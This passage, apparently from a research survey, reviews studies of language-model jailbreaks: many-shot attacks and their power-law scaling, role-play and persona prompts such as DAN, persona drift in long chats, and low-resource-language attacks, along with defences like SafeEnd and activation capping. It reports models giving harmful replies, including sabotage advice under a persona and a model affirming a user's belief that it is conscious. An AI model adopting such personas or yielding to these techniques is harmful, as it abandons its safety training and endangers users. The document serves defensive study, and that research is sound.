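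Part of the team repeated the attack with separate code on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. With 128 example dialogues, the attack succeeded on 31% of the requests against Claude 2.0, compared with 2% for the best attack the benchmark's creators had tried on that model.

### The power law

To see how the effect grows, Anil and colleagues measured how improbable the model found a particular harmful reply after n examples. Their measure was the negative log-likelihood, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the reply. Its unit is the nat. A reply that is certain scores 0 nats, and each additional nat makes the reply about 2.7 times less likely. On average, the results followed a power law:

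negative log-likelihood = C·n^(−α) + K

C sets the height at which the curve starts, α sets how fast it falls, and K is a floor that the curve never drops below, however many examples the prompt contains. If K is 0, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The line's height, which the researchers call the intercept, depends on C, and its steepness is the exponent α.

The numbers in the next table are invented. They show what happens when a defence changes one of the three quantities.

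| Case | C | α | K | After 4 examples | After 256 examples | Examples needed to reach 0.5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 nats (probability 0.02) | 0.5 nats (0.61) | 256 |
| C doubled | 16 | 0.5 | 0 | 8 nats (0.0003) | 1 nat (0.37) | 1,024 |
| α halved | 8 | 0.25 | 0 | 5.7 nats (0.003) | 2 nats (0.14) | 65,536 |
| K raised | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 6 nats (0.002) | 2.5 nats (0.08) | No number is enough |

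An attacker can cancel a doubling of C by making the prompt four times as long, even though the doubling looks impressive at 4 examples. Halving α is much harder to overcome, and adding examples cannot overcome a high enough K.

Anil and colleagues also tested the base model behind Claude 2.0 on six harmless question sets, including logic puzzles, trivia and common-sense questions, and found that correct answers became more likely with more examples, following the same law. They took this as evidence that the jailbreak relies on ordinary in-context learning. If so, removing the weakness might also damage a useful ability. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to have larger exponents, so they learned the harmful pattern from fewer examples.

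A shared curve is only modest evidence of a shared mechanism, though, because quite different processes could produce similar curves. Anil and colleagues also derived a power law from a toy model in which one component averages information over the examples.

### What safety training changes

Anil and colleagues tracked the curve as a model went through ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both raised the intercept, making the model less likely to give a harmful reply to a short prompt, but neither reduced the exponent. The researchers then trained models directly on the attack, using prompts with up to ten harmful examples followed by a harmless answer, and tested them on prompts with up to 30 examples. The intercept rose again, and the exponent barely changed.

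A higher intercept only raises the number of examples an attack needs. That may be enough to protect a model that accepts only short prompts. But attackers can combine many-shot jailbreaking with other techniques that lower the intercept again, so that they need far fewer examples.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reached a different conclusion, although Panickssery had also worked on the original study. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 conversations. Some were attacks that ended in a refusal or a polite answer, and the rest were ordinary exchanges that kept the model useful. On the insult test, the slope of the curve went from −0.013 before training to 0.001 after it, so further examples no longer helped the attacker. The slope for one set of harmful questions was still clearly negative, at −0.011. Two other language models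 judged the replies to attacks with up to 48 examples and found almost no successful jailbreaks of the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests than it had before training.

The two studies used different models and data, but the length of the training attacks may explain much of the disagreement. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with up to 10 examples and tested on attacks with up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 65 insults or 49 harmful answers and tested on up to 48, so their model was never tested on an attack much longer than those it had trained on. Qi and colleagues' recovery training had a similar limit with long prefills.

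Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that, for one set of questions, their defence would begin to fail at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They considered this safe because they took the model's limit to be 8,192 tokens. However, in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran models from the same Llama 3.1 family on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. If the defended model also accepts prompts that long, an attacker could easily include enough examples to reach the projected point of failure.

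A simpler defence is for the company hosting a chat model to remove from users' input the special markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. An attacker then has to imitate the markers with ordinary text. Even without fine-tuning, this stopped the jailbreaks in three of Ackerman and Panickssery's four test sets. It is less certain to work elsewhere, because Anil and colleagues found that changing the dialogue format altered the intercept but left the exponent almost the same. In their tests on Claude 2.0, unusual formats even seemed to make the attack more effective.

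### Examples as temporary fine-tuning

It is less clear why the examples jailbreak a model than how quickly they do so. One proposal is that reading them affects the model much as training on them would. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, describe the attack as fine-tuning that lasts only as long as the prompt.

Their evidence comes from the activations of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They recorded activations on separate harmful and harmless prompts and reduced them to two dimensions, where the two kinds of prompt formed different regions. Then they placed one harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples. With 1 example, the request was in the harmful region. It moved further from that region with each increase, and with 16 examples it was entirely on the harmless side.

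The map cannot show whether the model had stopped recognising the request as harmful. Aligned models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones, so a line between the two groups may separate refusal from answering as much as it separates harm from harmlessness. Work mentioned earlier found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. Showing which of them the examples had changed would require a probe trained to tell them apart.

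Chen and colleagues support the measurements with a derivation. In fine-tuning, each harmful example changes the weights to make its answer more likely. If the changes are small, the activations for a new request shift by roughly their combined effect. Earlier theoretical work showed that a model's processing of its context can be rewritten as a series of small weight changes, and Chen and colleagues argue that harmful examples in a prompt therefore act like training steps on the same examples.

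The derivation supports less than the paper claims. It shows how activations would move if the examples acted as a training step, but it takes that condition from the earlier work. It also averages the nudges from the examples. An average of similar nudges stays about the same size however many there are, so the equation does not by itself explain why 16 examples have a greater effect than 2. The steady drift is interesting, but other accounts can explain it equally well.

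### Examples as evidence about the speaker

Another proposal, a version of the persona-shift explanation, treats the examples as evidence about who is speaking. Each compliant answer makes it more plausible that this assistant is one that complies, and eventually the model predicts that the next answer will comply too.

Bayes' rule describes how such an estimate should change. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds of one hypothesis against another by how much more likely that evidence is under the first hypothesis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of a compliant assistant start at 1 to 99 and that each example is three times as likely to come from a compliant assistant as from a safe one. After four examples the odds are 81 to 99, a probability of 45%. After eight they are 6,561 to 99, or about 99%. If safety training reduced the starting probability to 1 in 10,000,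 the attacker would need only about four more examples to reach the same probability.

In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a formula for the effect of n examples and fitted it to models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They also compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. In their reading, alignment had lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour but not the model's ability to learn it from examples. This is similar to Anil and colleagues' finding that training changed the intercept but not the exponent.

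For harmful requests, however, alignment seems to have changed more than the starting odds. The fitted values imply that once the aligned model had fully settled on complying, it gave the compliant reply a probability of 0.39, compared with 0.85 for the base model. The fit was also much poorer on these requests, with a typical error of 19% to 121% of the average value, depending on the model, compared with at most 11% on the yes-or-no personality questions. Three other formulas, none of them based on Bayes' rule, fitted about as well overall, so Arora and colleagues say that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but do not prove it.

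Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put the idea to a harder test. They combined examples with steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations while it runs. In their model, examples supply evidence and steering shifts the starting odds, and the two simply add up:

log-odds of the persona = b + a·m + γ·N^(1−δ)

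Here b is the starting log-odds without steering, m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples, and a and γ are scaling constants. The exponent 1−δ makes later examples count for less than earlier ones. The persona becomes more likely than not when the log-odds rise above zero. With invented values of b = −4, γ = 1, δ = 0.5 and no steering, the log-odds reach zero at 16 examples, because the square root of 16 is 4. If safety training lowered b to −8, they would reach zero at 64 examples.

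Bigelow and colleagues tested this with personas such as a psychopath, a narcissist and a moral nihilist. They fitted the formula at some steering strengths and used it to predict how many examples would make the persona take over at other strengths. The predicted and observed numbers had a correlation of 0.97, which is impressive for predictions of a sudden change in behaviour under new conditions.

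It is still weaker evidence for a persona shift than it may appear. The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and only had to answer yes or no. More importantly, the researchers obtained similar results on a task with no persona at all, in which the examples swapped the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" on sentences from financial news. A model can evidently update its estimate of which task it is doing in the same way as its estimate of who is speaking. To show that many-shot jailbreaking changes the Assistant persona, researchers would have to measure that persona as the examples accumulate.

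### Long prompts without harmful examples

Both proposals assume that the content of the examples matters, which Kim and colleagues doubted. They attacked Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 50 clearly harmful requests and varied the text before the request, using harmful dialogues, harmless dialogues, continuous prose, a single dialogue repeated many times, or meaningless placeholder text.

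On the Llama models, harmless dialogues worked at least as well as harmful ones. Placeholder text was also at least comparable, and notably more effective on the Llama 3.1 models. When Kim and colleagues filled prompts of the same length with about 128, 512 or 2,048 dialogues, the success rate depended mainly on the length of the prompt and much less on the number of dialogues. The success rate tended to rise early on, fall as the prompt grew, and rise again near the maximum length. They concluded that long context itself weakens safety.

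If they are right, much of the theory about examples is irrelevant. However, each of these prompts also began with an instruction, and the main experiments used one that assigned the model a secret role. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted, and the success rate rose mainly near the maximum length. So the experiments largely show that a long prompt can strengthen or weaken a jailbreak that is already in it. In addition, Kim and colleagues counted successful attacks, whereas Anil and colleagues measured the probability of a given reply. A smooth change in that probability can produce an uneven change in the success rate.

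A further experiment suggests how both sets of results could be true. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, harmful examples made compliance more likely and harmless ones did not, as the other accounts predict. The aligned version showed the reverse. According to Kim and colleagues, Meta reported using fine-tuning to defend Llama 3.1 against many-shot jailbreaking. That training may have taught the model to treat harmful dialogues as a warning sign, without covering long harmless prompts that end with a harmful request. This would be a case of mismatched generalisation, though the experiment was not designed to test that explanation.

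### One refusal at the end of the prompt

Chen and colleagues used their fine-tuning account to design a defence. If harmful examples act as harmful training, a safe example should act as safety training. Their system, SafeEnd, adds one fixed dialogue to every prompt, after the user's request and just before the model replies. In the dialogue, a user makes a harmful request and the assistant refuses.

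| Model | Many-shot success on HarmBench, no defence | With SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

The paper reports these results for 32 examples. Elsewhere it reports the 63.5% for 64 examples and has Qwen reaching 39.5% only as the number rose from 32 to 256, so the undefended figures for the two small models are uncertain. With SafeEnd, attack success on both models stayed at around 4% or below for up to 256 examples. The side effects were small. Llama's refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, rose from 9.0% to 9.2%, and scores on general tests fell by less than one point.

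The table also shows that the larger commercial models were far less vulnerable to begin with. Anil and colleagues had worried that larger models would be more vulnerable because they learn faster from examples. These results do not refute that concern, because developers have probably trained newer models against the attack. However, the success rates on Claude 2.0 are a poor guide to later systems.

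On Llama, SafeEnd worked best when the refusal came at the end of the prompt. It reduced attack success from 63.5% to 58.0% with the refusal at the start, to 42.5% with it in the middle, and to 4.2% with it at the end. Anil and colleagues had seen something similar on Claude 2.0. Against an attack with 205 examples, placing refusals at the start reduced success only from 61% to 54%, while a written warning both before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%.

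The fine-tuning account that inspired the defence does not fit these results well. Chen and colleagues' approximation adds up the effects of the examples, so their order should not matter. They argue that one refusal can outweigh dozens of harmful examples because safety training has made refusals produce an unusually strong and concentrated signal. That might explain the size of the effect, but not why the same refusal does so little at the start. They also describe the refusal as pulling the activations for the request back into the safe region. But these models process text from left to right, so a refusal placed after the request cannot change the activations already computed for it. It can only affect later computation, when the model is about to reply.

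The simplest version of belief updating has the same problem, because Bayes' rule gives the same answer regardless of the order of the evidence. It could still work if the model gives more weight to recent evidence, or if a refusal at the end signals a change of speaker, but either assumption would need to be tested separately.

Several experiments could distinguish between the accounts more directly. If length alone weakens safety, then harmful dialogues, harmless dialogues and placeholder text should all weaken it equally in prompts of the same length that contain no other jailbreak. To test the fine-tuning account, researchers could train a copy of the model on the same examples and check whether this changes its activations and behaviour in the same way as putting the examples in the original model's prompt. If the examples cause a change of speaker, the model's answers to harmless questions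 should change too.

Even then, the fine-tuning and belief accounts might both be right, because a process that works like training inside the model could be how it updates its estimate of the speaker. Results on mismatched topics could fit either account. Anil and colleagues found that examples about discrimination alone did not make Claude 2.0 answer deceptive requests, while examples from every category except deception did. A reader judging how far an assistant's compliance extends would draw the same distinction, but a model trained on narrow data might also fail to generalise beyond it.

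### Whether the examples only change the opening

A defender of the early-token explanation could reply that the assistant begins by complying in nearly every example, so the model learns to begin that way too. Shallow safety alignment then does little to stop it from continuing. On this view, the examples raise the opening factor as a prefill does, but less directly.

Some of the evidence fits the early-token explanation. SafeEnd works when a refusal is the last text before the model's reply, where its influence on the opening words should be strongest. Anil and colleagues also found that the attack became more effective at every length when they added an agreeable opening phrase to each example and to the final request. When Arora and colleagues tested harmful requests, they started every example answer with "Here is how" and measured only the probability of those words. Those results therefore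 concern only the opening and cannot show how the examples affect the rest of the reply.

The yes-or-no personality tests do not help either, because the first word is the whole answer. All of the persona results from Bigelow and colleagues have this problem, as does much of the other evidence for belief updating.

The early-token explanation fits the insult test less well. The questions were harmless, and one was whether the assistant knew anything about Cantonese opera. An aligned model would have answered politely, so the attack had no opening refusal to displace. The example dialogues changed how the assistant treated the user, and fewer were needed than for harmful requests. On the strong reading, the early-token explanation does not cover this case at all. It may still be correct for harmful requests, where a refusal is the normal response.

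Researchers would need to measure the effect token by token to settle the matter for those requests. Anil and colleagues' procedure adds up the values for every token of the harmful answer, and Ackerman and Panickssery report an average over the tokens, so neither curve shows which part of the reply became more likely. Suppose that 256 examples reduce the negative log-likelihood of a reply from 40 nats to 20. If the first five tokens accounted for 18 nats of that reduction, the early-token explanation would have strong support. If the reduction was spread over the whole reply, the examples would be doing more than supplying an opening. Researchers would also need to compare the results with those from harmless examples in the same style, because a model with 256 answers in its prompt can better predict the format and wording of the next one, whether or not the content is harmful.

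In a more decisive experiment, researchers would give the model a full set of harmful examples, fix the usual refusal words as the start of its reply and let it continue. If the model still answers the request, the examples must have changed something beyond the first few tokens.

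## Role-play and persona prompts

A role-play jailbreak explicitly asks the model to play a different character, a change that long lists of example dialogues may cause indirectly. The user tells the model to be someone who would answer a harmful request, such as a broker who arranges insider trading, and then asks that character for advice. The request is in plain language, and the user doesn't dictate the first words of the reply.

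If the early-token explanation covers role-play and persona prompts, the role must work by preventing a refusal the model would otherwise have given. According to the persona hypothesis, the role makes the model speak as a different character, and the missing refusal is only one effect of that change.

### One model, many characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a pretrained model to an author. Suppose that in a story, a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue the story well, the model has to predict what he would do, which depends on his goals and beliefs. Later training refines the model's picture of one character, the Assistant, but the model is still predicting what that character would say.

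On this view, every training example is evidence about the kind of character who would have written it. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models then expressed a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. A person who hides flaws in code is more likely than most to be malicious. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the effect disappeared, because doing what the user asked doesn't suggest malice. A prompt can also provide evidence about the character.

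Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour this idea explains. They doubt that a model predicts a more compliant Assistant when a request ends in a meaningless adversarial suffix. They suggest that the suffix interferes with the simulation and forces an agreeable opening, from which the model infers that the Assistant is complying. This account is close to the early-token explanation. They also report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoids continuing some extremely dangerous texts with no Assistant in them. Some effects of its safety training must therefore extend beyond the Assistant character, and changing the character alone would not remove them.

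Chen, Arditi and colleagues (a different team from the one behind SafeEnd) supplied an independent measure of character in 2025 with persona vectors. To compute one, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, researchers collect activations from replies that show a trait and from replies that do not, and subtract one average from the other:

persona vector = mean activations with the trait − mean activations without it

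Researchers can then measure how far new activations point in that direction, or add the vector to the activations to strengthen the trait. Marks and colleagues report that adding vectors for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy causes the matching behaviour, and that training data, system prompts and examples in a prompt can shift a model's activations along these vectors.

### Measuring distance from the Assistant

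In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues applied the same method to whole characters. They studied three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, including a reviewer, a gamer, an oracle and a ghost. Each role had five system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation. The researchers combined these with 240 questions to get 1,200 replies per role. Another language model judged how fully each reply expressed the role, and the researchers discarded replies that failed to express it. They averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get a vector for each role. They also collected 1,200 replies from each model behaving normally.

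They then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the leading direction had fantastical characters such as ghosts and bards at one end, and consultants, reviewers and evaluators at the other. The normal assistant sat almost at the professional end, only 3% of the range away from it. On the other main directions it was somewhere in the middle. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis directly:

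Assistant Axis = mean activations of the normal assistant − mean vector of the fully played roles

A model's position on the axis is the projection of its activations onto this direction. A high value means the activations resemble those of the normal assistant, and a low value means they resemble those of the average role.

The axis seems to exist before safety training. When Lu and colleagues ran the role-play transcripts through Gemma's base model, its leading direction was almost the same as the aligned model's (cosine similarity 0.93). Some of that similarity must come from the shared text, since the aligned model had written the replies in the transcripts. A steering test is more convincing. They gave two base models unfinished sentences such as "My job is to" and pushed the models' activations towards the Assistant. The models then wrote more often as helpful professionals, such as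 therapists or consultants, and less often described a religious purpose. This fits the claim that later training selects and refines a character the model could already play.

Steering an aligned model away from the Assistant weakened its identity. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and asked for its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, but with steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

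The axis is still a rough measure. Together, the directions that separate the roles account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. Using the axis also assumes that being the Assistant corresponds to a single straight line, which Lu and colleagues think is probably wrong. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that the line varies with the language of the conversation.

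### Harmless answers instead of refusals

To test whether the axis affects jailbreaks, Lu and colleagues used a published set of prompts that assign the model a harmful persona. They sampled 1,100 pairs of personas and questions across 44 categories of harm. With the personas, the models gave harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Without a persona, they gave harmful replies to the same questions 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. A language model scored the replies and agreed with a human evaluator on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

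Steering towards the Assistant made harmful replies much less common, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some of the models. Most of the time, the model still answered the question but gave harmless advice. For example, Llama was playing an eco-extremist when the user asked how to disrupt businesses that damage the environment. It recommended sabotage without steering, but boycotts and reports to regulators when steered.

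These results fit poorly with an account centred on refusal openings, because most of the replies that became safe again did not begin with a refusal. In another published example, Qwen was playing a business owner who evades taxes and was asked how to reduce overhead costs. The steered reply opened as compliantly as a harmful answer would, by offering "some effective strategies", but went on to discuss supplier contracts and outsourcing.

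This is partly because some of the questions are harmless. A model with no persona would help someone who asked how to reduce overhead costs, so the jailbreak had no opening refusal to displace. The harm came from the persona. Other questions, such as one about carrying out a ransomware attack, are plainly harmful and would normally lead to a refusal. Lu and colleagues do not report results separately for the two types, so it is unclear how many of the successful jailbreaks removed a refusal and how many turned a harmless answer into a harmful one. The early-token explanation could still be right about the openly harmful questions.

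A defender of the early-token explanation could also widen it to say that the first words in the persona's voice may commit the model to that persona, just as "I cannot" commits it to refusing. This is plausible, but Qi and colleagues' evidence concerns refusal phrases and the training that makes them likely. A claim about tone of voice would need its own evidence, and it is not clear that recovery training would return a model to its usual character.

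Steering also does not necessarily restore the Assistant's judgement. In one example, the user asked Qwen, which was playing a human trafficker, how it identified suitable targets. The steered model gave general advice about recruiting employees, and seems to have lost track of the role and misread the question. Some of the harmless answers may have been accidents of this kind, but the published examples are a selection, so we cannot tell from them how often this happened.

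### Activation capping

Constant steering pushes on every reply, including those that were never in danger. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which intervenes only when the activations fall below a set point on the axis. The rule is

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activations' position on the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the position is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below τ, the rule adds just enough of v to bring the position up to τ.

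The following example uses invented numbers and only two dimensions, with v = (1, 0) and τ = 3. The second coordinate of each vector represents everything in the activations that is unrelated to the axis.

| Activations before | Position on the axis | Value of the minimum | Activations after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4) | 5 | 0 | (5, 4) |
| (1, 4) | 1 | −2 | (3, 4) |
| (−2, 4) | −2 | −5 | (3, 4) |

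The cap leaves the second number unchanged, so in principle it corrects the model's character without removing information about the topic. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their role-play data, which was close to the average for normal assistant replies. A useful effect required capping several neighbouring layers at once (8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama). They did not report capping results for Gemma.

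With the best settings, capping reduced the rate of harmful replies to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose those settings by comparing many options on the same kinds of test, so the 60% figure may be somewhat optimistic. About 40% of harmful replies remained, so a persona jailbreak that worked 80% of the time before capping would still work about 32% of the time afterwards.

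It is unclear why so many harmful replies survive the cap. The model may leave the Assistant's character in ways that a single direction doesn't capture, or some harmful replies may be unrelated to character. The cap also allows any position down to the Assistant's average, and some harmful replies may come from positions above that average.

Capping can't show where in a reply the failure starts, because Lu and colleagues applied both capping and steering at every token, including those in the user's prompt. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) narrows this down a little with a small experiment that replayed one conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into another persona, and capped the activations only while the model was writing. The model's position on the axis stayed near the Assistant during its replies. While the model read the user's messages, its position was largely the same whichever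 persona had been answering, which suggests that the axis then describes the user. So, at least in this conversation, the character seems to depend on what happens during the reply, but the experiment did not separate the opening from the rest of the reply.

Researchers could test the early-token explanation on persona jailbreaks by capping only the first five tokens of each reply in one run and only the later tokens in another. If the early cap removed most of the harm, the opening would matter for these jailbreaks too. If the later cap also removed most of it, the persona would have to be affecting the whole reply.

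### Position on the axis and later harm

A harmful reply might itself lower a model's position, which would make a low position a result of the jailbreak. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by using two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model took on one of the 275 roles and answered an unrelated question. In the second, the user asked a harmful question. With 10 first questions per role and 440 harmful follow-ups, there are about 1.2 million combinations.

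The position measured during the first reply had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful replies in the second turn, so it accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Models that stayed near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful replies. Results for models further away varied widely, depending on which character they had adopted. For example, "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful replies more often.

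The axis therefore measures how far the model has moved from the Assistant persona, not how moral the new character is. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the Assistant persona makes harmful traits possible but not inevitable. The correlation also does not establish causation, because the instruction to play a demon could separately lower the model's position on the axis and cause the later harm. The steering results are needed to show that the position itself has an effect.

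One longer conversation suggests that the change is reversible. Qwen accepted the insider-trading role and answered several unethical questions, with its position far from the Assistant. Questions about the broker's background moved it further away, while requests for ordinary explanations moved it back. After enough of those requests, Qwen returned to its normal range and, in half of the repeated runs, refused a request about obtaining a fake passport. This happened with the jailbreak still in the conversation and without additional training or a supplied refusal opening. In a replay of the conversation with capping, Qwen still played the broker but refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives.

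### Drift without a role-play prompt

Models can also drift away from the Assistant persona when nobody asks them to. Lu and colleagues had three stronger models play human users in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. They ran 100 conversations per topic for each pairing of models.

Coding conversations barely moved the models from their usual position. Writing conversations were mostly stable too, although Gemma drifted somewhat when users asked for a particular creative voice. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, all three models moved well away from the Assistant. The messages that came before the models were furthest from the Assistant included emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its own experience. Requests for checklists, technical explanations or edits kept the models near the Assistant.

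Lu and colleagues converted about 15,000 user messages into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and used them to predict the model's position in its next reply. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in how the position changed from the previous reply. The researchers concluded that the position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on the model's previous position.

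"Drift" is therefore slightly misleading. Each message seems to prompt the model to respond as a certain kind of speaker, and therapy-like conversations keep prompting one that is unlike the Assistant. If each emotional message instead pushed the model a little further from wherever it already was, the message should predict the change well. The high R² may partly reflect topic, since embeddings easily distinguish a coding question from a personal confession. Each message also depends on the conversation before it. A better test would give the model the same message after different histories.

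The coding result may not apply to newer uses of AI. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from 10 organisations in long sessions where they worked as coding agents. Seventeen of them scored 0.30 or more on its measure of drift, on which the models' scores ranged from −0.15 to 1.00. The changes mainly affected the models' tone and how they described themselves. Replacing the earlier conversation with a summary did not reliably restore their usual character. The sessions were much longer than Lu and colleagues' coding chats, and the two studies measured drift differently, so the results don't contradict each other.

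Some of the drift led to harmful replies. One simulated user became increasingly convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen encouraged the belief and told the user that they were not losing touch with reality. With capping, it answered the same messages more cautiously. A refusal opening has little to do with this failure, because a good reply to a troubled user would rarely begin with "I cannot". But these are individual conversations with simulated users, and all three models are open and ran without a reasoning stage. The conversations show that such failures can happen, but they are weak evidence of how often people encounter them.

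### Role play as a conflict of objectives

Wei and colleagues offered a simpler account of role-play prompts three years earlier. They treat DAN, a prompt that ChatGPT users shared widely, as another case of competing objectives. The prompt gives detailed instructions for playing a character called DAN and tells the model to begin its reply with the character's name in brackets. On this account, the model is still the Assistant while it plays DAN, and following the instruction to play the character has outweighed refusing.

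Both this account and the early-token explanation apply to a prompt like DAN, because the label it asks for fixes how the response begins. Recovery training might therefore help, but the shared jailbreak prompts that Qi and colleagues tested rarely worked even before that training.

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) placed openly harmful requests inside four fictional settings, such as a military intelligence task, and tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain requests, but between 0% and 10.4%, on average across the settings, of those in the fictional settings. To separate the effects of the prompt's parts, the researchers then added and removed the persona, the scenario, and the closing instructions about the task and the form of the answer.

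| Component added | What the prompt already contained | Increase in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Closing instructions | Scenario | 53.7 percentage points |
| Scenario | Closing instructions | 38.4 points |
| Persona | Scenario and closing instructions | 12.4 points |

The persona contributed the least and the instructions a great deal, which favours the competing-objectives explanation. But the roles in this study were respectable, such as analysts, whereas the personas in Lu and colleagues' jailbreaks were extremists, traffickers and fraudsters. There is no reason to expect an analyst to have worse morals than the Assistant. The persona was also tested last, after the other components had removed most refusals, so it had little left to add.

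Chowdhury and colleagues also looked for the point at which the model's response to harm weakened. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and calculated the average difference in activations between the two sets. If r is this difference without role play and δ is the difference with it, then

score = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

A score of 1 means the difference is as strong as before along the original direction, and 0 means it is gone along that direction. With the made-up values r = (2, 0) and δ = (1.5, 1), the score is 0.75.

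In three of the models, for requests where role play had removed the refusal, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 over the words of the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens just before the reply. Where the model still refused, the score at those later tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. The models apparently still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but much less of that distinction reached the point where the reply begins. Mismatched generalisation is therefore an unlikely explanation for these prompts. The result also fits the strong reading of the early-token explanation, which predicts that harm remains detectable even when the model does not refuse.

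The researchers then edited the activations at the tokens just before the reply, without changing the prompt. When they reversed the effect of the scenario or the closing instructions in prompts without a persona, harmful answers to new requests fell in all four models, by 11 to 72 percentage points on average. A change made before the first word can therefore restore safety, but some of the apparent improvement was a general tendency to refuse. Reversing the scenario's effect also made Llama refuse 33.5 percentage points more of the harmless requests, and Gemma 87.4 points more.

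Results from inside the models also make it harder to draw a clear line between an Assistant who is acting and a new speaker. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features, to compare normal replies, role play and stories in a small Gemma model. Features that produced Assistant-like behaviour were also active during role play, though less strongly. In the middle and later layers, they were absent from the story characters. This suggests that a role-playing model is still partly the Assistant. The study used harmless roles, such as a janitor and a dog, so it doesn't show whether the same holds when a persona answers a harmful request.

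*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested whether removing the new persona brings the refusal back, using a language model that does not have the usual transformer design. Suppressing the direction that the role-play prompt had added left the attack success rate at 79.5%. Strengthening the refusal direction reduced it to 38.0%, and doing both reduced it to 17.5%. The new persona therefore does not seem to be the whole cause. Lu and colleagues' steering restores the Assistant, which is evidently not the same as removing a role. The two directions were related differently in the transformers the study examined, so the result may not apply to them.

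Competing objectives therefore explains much of what happens when a prompt combines a role with strict instructions and an openly harmful request. It can also explain the difference between the angel and the demon, because playing a demon faithfully conflicts with being harmless and playing an angel does not. The effect of capping is harder to interpret, since a higher position on the axis might strengthen the goal of avoiding harm. But instruction-following scores didn't change, which suggests that capping doesn't work by making the model less obedient in general.

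The therapy-like and philosophical conversations are the best evidence that persona shift explains something competing objectives do not. Users in them neither asked the model to play a part nor told it not to refuse, but it still moved away from the Assistant end of the axis. Competing objectives may well explain the conversation about consciousness, where the model could have put pleasing the user ahead of its other goals. But models also have the goal of pleasing the user in coding conversations, and there they stayed close to the Assistant.

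## Requests in low-resource languages

A low-resource language is one in which a model has little text to learn from. Researchers usually measure this by the language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that is the main source of pretraining data for most language models. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) counted a language as high-resource if it made up more than 1% of the archive, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. The number of speakers is a poor guide to a language's category, since they counted Bengali as low-resource even though it has about 285 million native speakers.

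An attacker translates a harmful request into a low-resource language, then translates the reply back. The request does not specify the reply's opening words, assign the model a character or include examples. Speakers of the language can also get harmful replies without intending an attack.

### The first measurements

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated the 520 harmful requests in the AdvBench test set into 12 languages with Google Translate. They sent the translations to GPT-4, translated the replies back into English and labelled them by hand.

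| Language of the request | Harmful | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0% |
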